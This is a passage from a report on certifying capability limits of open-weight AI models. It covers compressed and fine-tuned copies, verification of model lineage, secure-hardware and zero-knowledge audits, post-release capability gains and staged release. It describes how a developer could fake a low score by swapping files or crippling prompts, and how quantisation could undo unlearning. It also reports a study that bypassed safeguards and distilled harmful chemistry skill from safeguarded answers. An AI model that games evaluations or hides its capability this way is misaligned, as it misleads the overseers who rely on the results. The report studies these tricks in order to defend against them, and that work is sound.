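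A certificate for the original model usually holds for a compressed copy, but there are exceptions. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. If the original scored low partly because it refused some tasks, a compressed copy that refuses less could score higher.

Rounding could also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Suppose a quantised file can store only multiples of 0.1, and unlearning moved one weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so quantisation erases the change. If this happened to most of the weights unlearning adjusted, the quantised file would behave much like the model before unlearning. The risk is greatest when unlearning makes only small changes. A certifier who has already tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning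 the 16-bit file will have found some of what rounding could bring back, but should still test the quantised file directly.

Compression sometimes includes new training. The engineer at Separate Concerns describes shrinking layers by distillation and occasionally designing a new model for phones, then distilling the whole original into it. Such a model has new weights, and if its training included other data or a stronger teacher, it could do things the original couldn't.

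A compressed file may also make up for lower accuracy with speed. On an Apple M5 Max chip, the 1-bit Bonsai generates 87 tokens per second and the ternary version 58, so a user can make three attempts with the 1-bit version in the time two take with the ternary. If success is rare and attempts are independent, those three attempts are more likely to produce a success as long as the 1-bit version's success rate is above two thirds of the ternary's. Model M's claim fixes the number of attempts at ten, so speed doesn't affect it, but a claim that limited only the user's time would have to account for speed.

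With fine-tuned and merged models, the error can go in either direction. A merged model may inherit skills from a parent that nobody certified. Read literally, Model M's claim covers "any version" that the named user can make, including merges with any compatible downloadable model. The certifier should either try such merges during elicitation or exclude them from the claim.

The certificate could then list what it offers for each kind of copy:

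| Copy of Model M | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developer's 16-bit file | Full elicitation, a search for hidden ability and the final test |
| Developer's 4-bit file | Its own final test and a signed record of the conversion |
| Copy that the named user fine-tunes or quantises | The elicitation results for the original, but no test of the copy |
| Copy that a company makes with a larger budget | None until someone tests it |
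| Merged model | None, unless the certifier tried similar merges |

Testing the 4-bit file separately doesn't make a false certificate more likely if every listed file has to pass, but it gives a true claim another chance to fail through bad luck. An outside company may also release a phone version like Bonsai weeks after the certificate is issued. The certifier can test the new file and add its hash to the list, but until then the file has no certificate, even if its name includes "Model M".

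### Identifying an unlisted copy

A company that finds an unsigned model on its laptops can't use a hash to tell whether the model came from Model M, because the method has to work even after someone has changed the weights.

Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes software that checks whether one model was derived from another. The software first compares the two models' designs. If that is inconclusive, it compares their weights in five ways, including a direct comparison of a sample of weights from corresponding layers. These weights show almost no correlation between models from separate training runs, even when the designs are identical, whereas fine-tuning preserves much of the original pattern.

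Cisco tested the software on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related. It got 107 right, including every ordinary case of fine-tuning and quantisation. Going by the published error rates, it missed three related pairs and matched one unrelated pair. The errors involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers of half the width. Phone developers make changes of this kind, so the software may miss some of the copies that a certifier of small models most wants to trace.

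Some models also have more than one origin. Cisco uses the term "provenance entanglement" for models that inherit weights, training data or a distillation teacher from several organisations. Its example is some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which, according to public documentation, started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. Finding that a file descends from Model M therefore doesn't rule out another source of ability. The company can use the finding to choose which certificate to consult and which tests to repeat, but it still has to run those tests.

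### Proving a score without showing the weights

Before release, a developer may refuse to hand over Model M's weights, while the certifier wants to keep its test tasks secret from the developer. They can then run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose hardware isolates it from the machine's owner and encrypts its memory.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

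1. The secure environment starts from published software. Its chip measures that software and signs the measurement with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
2. The developer and the certifier check the signed measurement. The developer then sends the weights in encrypted form, and the certifier does the same with the test program and tasks.
3. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall score.
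4. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the tasks. The environment publishes this statement in a public log.

Anyone who later downloads Model M can compare its hash with the one in the log. The prototype can also quantise a model inside the secure environment and sign a statement that the quantised file came from the original, so outsiders can verify the conversion before the weights are public.

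This security makes testing slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts per benchmark. Their environment couldn't use graphics processors, so the model generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. If every token took that long, one attempt of 50 million tokens would take more than 300 days and cost $2,900, even though this model has less than a third of Model M's parameters.

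Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on graphics processors that support secure environments. At the earlier estimate of $5 per attempt, ten attempts at each of 500 tasks cost $25,000, so a fivefold overhead would bring the final test to $125,000. That is expensive for a small developer but not prohibitive. Hacking tasks would add engineering work, because the practice systems the model attacks would also have to run in an environment the chip can measure.

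They also suggest that a developer could use an audit of the quantised model as a valid approximation for the full one. This is unsafe for an upper bound, because the full model may be more capable. Their 4-bit model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the 16-bit version answered 58.9%. They attribute the difference to the lower precision and a smaller context. A certifier could accept the 4-bit result for the 4-bit file, but not as a limit on the 16-bit file.

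Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. The article describes a standard from the security company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until a machine proves it meets the developer's conditions. This would tie a model to approved running conditions as well as to a file, but a model released this way would no longer be open-weight.

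Cryptography can replace the trusted chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to model testing. The software converts the model's arithmetic into a long list of conditions. For each test question, the developer generates a proof that weights with a particular hash produced a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights.

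Generating the proofs was slow. The largest language model in their main results had only 250,000 parameters, yet proving the step that produces one token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took under 3 seconds. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. If it also grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one token from a 27-billion-parameter model would take more than nine years. Later methods may be much faster, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described this approach as orders of magnitude slower.

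A company that keeps its weights private could test one model and serve users another. South and colleagues propose letting users challenge any answer. The company must then prove that weights with the same hash as the tested ones can produce that answer. If the company used another model for 10% of its answers, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one of them. Everyday use then requires proofs only for challenged answers, but the test still requires one for every question, which would be impractical for Model M at the speeds South and colleagues measured.

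Both methods prove that a test took place and produced a certain score, but not that the test was good. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The problem is more serious when a developer claims an upper bound on a model's capability than when it advertises a strong model. A high score is hard to get without a capable model, but a developer can get a low score and a valid proof of it by switching off reasoning, supplying a poor prompt or submitting a different, weaker file.

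The certifier should therefore choose the test program and settings itself, and users should check that the hash in the proof matches the file they downloaded. The log should record the start of every test so the certifier can count them all.

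## After release: why a distributed model is harder to vouch for than a hosted one

Once the developer publishes Model M's weights, nobody can take them back if the certifier turns out to be wrong. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and with them some control over nearly everything that a certificate depends on:

| | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
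| Version | The provider chooses it and can replace it for everyone at once | Each user keeps whichever copy they like |
| Tools | The provider chooses the built-in tools, though users can often connect their own | The user chooses |
| Number of attempts | The provider can charge for them and cap them | Only the user's time and computing power limit them |
| Further training | Possible only if the provider offers it, and the provider can check the data | Anyone can do it, on any data |
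| Signs of misuse | The provider can look for them in its logs | Usually nobody sees them |
| Correcting a wrong verdict | The provider can restrict or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes a case in which people used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Anthropic saw the misuse and banned the accounts. If they had run a model on their own computers, no provider would have had logs to read or accounts to ban.

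*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, says that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights.

A certifier can therefore accept a higher risk of error for a hosted model than for a downloaded one. Suppose a false certificate allows misuse at a steady rate. If a provider notices after two weeks and withdraws the model, only about one fiftieth of two years' misuse takes place. The certifier of a downloaded model would have to be wrong about one fiftieth as often to keep average misuse over two years equally low. Real misuse isn't steady, and a provider may notice late or never, but a standard of evidence good enough for a hosted model may still be too low for a downloaded one.

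### What open weights make easier

Hosting has drawbacks for a certifier too. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, and outsiders have no file to hash to check whether it has changed. AISI lists one benefit of open-weight models as the fact that providers cannot change or retire them once people are using them. Anyone who has the file that Model M's certifier tested can test it again years later.

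Outsiders do test released models themselves. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested small reasoning models from several groups in the same way, and many scored well below what their makers had reported. The researchers could also vary the settings and hardware and repeat each test with different random seeds. They published their code, prompts and results so others can check their work.

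Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to test. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a simulated attack of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is still far larger than Model M. Defenders also benefit from open weights. CBS News mentions that Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, used open models to investigate an attack.

So each experiment on Model M is easier than it would be on a hosted model, but the claim is harder to establish. A hosted model's certificate only has to cover what customers can do through the provider's service, while Model M's has to cover everything the named user can do with the file, including by methods that other people publish later.

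### How one small model outgrew its first scores

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, in September 2024. Other groups have since trained it further. AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, gives a rough measure of how much the model has improved. The 2025 edition has 30 problems with whole-number answers, so guessing rarely works. The scores and costs below come from *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the report on the last model in the table.

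| Model | Trained from | AIME 2025 score | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | – | 4.3% | Not given |
| DeepSeek's distilled version | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.7% | Not given |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's version | 31.5% | $4,500 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4% | $7,800 |

The original model solved about one problem in an average run, and VibeThinker solved about 22. The number of parameters stayed the same.

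DeepSeek made its version of the Qwen model in January 2025 by fine-tuning it on reasoning written by R1, DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter model. Luo, Tan and colleagues then built DeepScaleR by training that version with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems, rewarding only correct answers, according to Agentica's model card, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*. They report using 3,800 hours on NVIDIA A100 processors. The $4,500 cost of this training doesn't include what DeepSeek had already spent.

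The Chinese company Weibo built VibeThinker from the original Qwen model. It first trained the model to produce many different solutions, then used reinforcement learning that focused on problems the model solved about half the time. The $7,800 is the cost of renting processors for about 3,900 hours.

The exact gains are uncertain. With only 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the tests themselves, DeepSeek's version scored 22.3%, give or take 5.2 points, and DeepScaleR scored 30.3%, give or take 4.3. Both results are close to the published ones, but their ranges overlap. The improvement from 4.3% to 74.4% is too large to be this kind of noise, though the VibeThinker score comes from Weibo itself.

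The models may also have seen some test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a popular test, 20% of those in AIME 2024, and none of those in AIME 2025. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems and none from either AIME.

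Xu and colleagues reply that the original Qwen model could not have memorised the AIME 2025 problems because it came out before they existed. This is convincing for the original model, but Weibo trained VibeThinker later, mostly on public data. Weibo removed training examples that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test problem, a filter that would miss reworded problems.

Results from a newer model suggest that leaked problems are not the main explanation. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, another older model, and reports 94.3% on AIME 2026. The website also accepted 96.1% of the model's solutions to programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, a period that ended about two weeks before the report came out. These are also Weibo's own results.

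Some of the improvement probably came from better elicitation rather than new ability. The original Qwen model scored 16.4% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which did much worse on MATH-500 when they used its official prompt format.

If someone had certified in September 2024 that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved fewer than 5% of problems like these, its score of 4.3% would have seemed to support the claim. DeepSeek's version would have exceeded the limit four months later. A certifier with a budget of $50,000, as in the example for Model M, could have paid for VibeThinker's training six times over. But DeepSeek had not yet published R1 or the method behind it, so the certifier would have had to invent the method.

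A computer can check the results of many hacking tasks, as it can in mathematics, so similar training could work for hacking. VibeThinker improved less in knowledge than in mathematics, and it remained 20 to 40 points behind the leading models on GPQA Diamond.

Training DeepScaleR or VibeThinker cost more than the $1,000 that Model M's claim allows, but anyone can download the trained models for free. Model M's certificate covers only versions that the named user can make, so a version that a stranger improved for $7,800 would not strictly refute it. Someone could still use that version to attack a hospital, so the certifier should treat the appearance of such a copy as a reason to test again.

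### Training on a frontier model's harmless answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harmless-looking answers that a frontier model's safeguards allow could make an open model more dangerous. They took open models that no longer refused requests, fine-tuned them on such answers, and compared each model's performance before and after on eight tasks related to chemical weapons.

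Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the training closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{frontier model's score} - \text{score before}}$$

If an open model scored 2 before training and 3 afterwards, while the frontier model scored 6, the training would have recovered 25% of the gap. The researchers bypassed the frontier model's safeguards before scoring it.

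With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B recovered about 39% of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, recovered 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or made the model worse, so most of the gain came from the stronger teacher.

The safeguards helped. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 50.9% of the gap when trained on openly harmful answers and 33.7% when trained on harmless ones. But using a newer teacher model made a bigger difference. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same open model on harmless answers from Claude Opus 4, it recovered 71.1% of the original gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Successive releases from both Anthropic and OpenAI were better teachers.

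These figures measure the quality of written answers, and nobody tested whether the answers would work in practice. Another AI model graded the answers. It agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs they compared, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. The study also covers only one subject and uses models that are now old. The exact percentages may not apply to hacking, but the dependence on the teacher matters for any claim that allows fine-tuning.

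### How other models can make a certificate out of date

The claim about Model M covers users who buy training examples from a commercial AI model. If a much better commercial model comes out two months after the test, those users can buy better examples. The claim could then be false even though Model M's weights, and therefore its hash, haven't changed.

Model M might need to improve only slightly to reach the 5% limit. Suppose the new model solves 80% of practitioner-level tasks, while Model M still solves 2.7% after all the certifier's efforts. Model M would reach the limit by gaining 2.3 points, which is about 3% of the 77.3-point gap between the two models.

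Hacking skill may be harder to pass from one model to another than knowledge of chemistry. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful hacking attempts, gpt-oss's score rose by at most four percentage points. OpenAI was disappointed, but a four-point gain would more than double Model M's score, from 2.7% to 6.7%.

The certifier could avoid the problem by limiting the claim to teacher models available on the day of the test. That claim would stay true for longer, but it would no longer describe what people can do with Model M. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead recommend reassessing this risk frequently, and suggest that open-source developers allow for future frontier models in pre-release tests.

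A user who buys training examples from a hosted model leaves a record with its provider, which may refuse the request or close the account. Strong open-weight models remove this obstacle, so their progress can also affect what small models can be trained to do.

AISI measured this progress on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. The easiest tasks suited technical people with little security experience, and the hardest suited experts with at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hosted models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

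On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. Overall, AISI puts open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

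Both open models that AISI tested were large (GLM-5.2 would take up about 377 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight), so the results don't show that a model of Model M's size can do these tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and says that its setup probably underestimates them slightly, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. If open models do catch up that quickly, users will be able to get training examples from models that strong without going through a provider.

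### Margins, expiry dates and re-testing

A safety margin can absorb some later improvement. DeepScaleR scored 1.4 times as high as DeepSeek's version, and the same relative gain would take Model M from 2.7% to about 3.7%, still within the limit. VibeThinker scored 17 times as high as the original Qwen model, and that gain would take Model M to about 47%. This second comparison is harsh, because Model M's 2.7% already includes the certifier's own training, but it shows that a margin of two or three points offers no protection against a major new method. Failure on much easier tasks is still better protection than a margin.

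An expiry date limits how long people rely on old evidence. Six months is a reasonable maximum for Model M, given that DeepSeek transformed the Qwen model within four months and that large open models are four to seven months behind the frontier. The date marks when a company or regulator should stop relying on the certificate unless the certifier has renewed it, though anyone can still run the file.

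Some events should lead to a new test before that date:

- Someone publishes a version of Model M that does much better on hacking or coding tasks.
- A new model, hosted or open-weight, clearly beats the one that supplied the certifier's training examples.
- New agent software or a new training method greatly improves other models of about the same size.
- Investigators link Model M to an attack that, according to the certificate, was beyond it.

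The certificate should say who watches for these events, because otherwise probably nobody will. It should also set a threshold that triggers a full test. For example, the certifier could give Model M ten attempts at each of 100 practice tasks every month, using the best new methods. At $5 per attempt, this would cost $5,000 a month.

If seven or more solved tasks led to a full test, the check would give a false alarm in about 2% of months while the true rate stayed at 2.7%. If the rate rose to 10%, the check would have about an 88% chance of catching it in any given month. A check this small could easily miss a rise to 6%, so it can't replace the full test at renewal.

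The full test needs new secret tasks because the old ones may have leaked into training data. Leaked tasks would make Model M look more capable than it is. That is safer than underestimating the model, but it could keep a developer from getting a certificate that its model deserved.

Small changes in score may also come from the test itself. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on five sets of computers, and its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8%. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests like this one. The certifier should therefore rerun the original file on the same hardware as any modified copy before concluding that the copy is stronger.

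The provider of a hosted model can fund checks after release from user fees, but people who download Model M may pay nothing. Before issuing the certificate, the certifier could require the developer to set aside the money for monitoring and one full re-test.

### Staged release

A developer can keep some control for longer by releasing a model in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness that depend on how well the developer has shown the model to be safe. Under this proposal, a developer should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that it can effectively reduce the risks.

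The developer of Model M might first offer it as a hosted service and watch how people use it. If something went wrong during this stage, the developer could switch the model off. Next, the developer could give the weights to a few dozen outside researchers and pay them for any method that breaks the 5% limit, before finally publishing the weights.

Users can't freely retrain the model during the hosted stage, so that stage doesn't test retraining, which is most likely to invalidate the certificate. The second stage is more informative, but the weights may leak, and the few dozen people in it will try fewer ideas than the public would. A stage lasting a few weeks would also have missed the improvements to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the first of which took four months. Few companies will want to wait that long when a rival may publish a better model in the meantime.

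A short delay can still be useful when a developer has specific doubts. OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, according to Özcan and colleagues.

### Who would act if the certificate turned out to be wrong

If Model M turned out to be much more capable than certified, the certifier could withdraw the certificate and publish the hashes of the affected files. The developer could stop offering the model, and websites that host copies could remove them. A company could search its laptops for files with those hashes and delete them, although it would miss altered copies. None of these steps would stop an attacker who already had the model from using it.

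Licences do little to control how people use a model after release. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. They also note that the European Union's voluntary code of practice recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The code instead encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks.

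No single organisation controls the copies, so the certificate should name a person at the certifier who receives reports and another at the developer who must respond, with a deadline for each. A regulator that exempts Model M from duties because of the certificate should decide in advance what happens to the exemption if the certifier withdraws the certificate.

The most useful response to a false certificate may come from software makers and security teams, even though they have no control over the model. AISI sees the lag between hosted and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A false certificate shortens that time, so the certifier should quickly tell these defenders what kinds of flaw Model M can find. They can then look for those flaws in their own systems and fix them.
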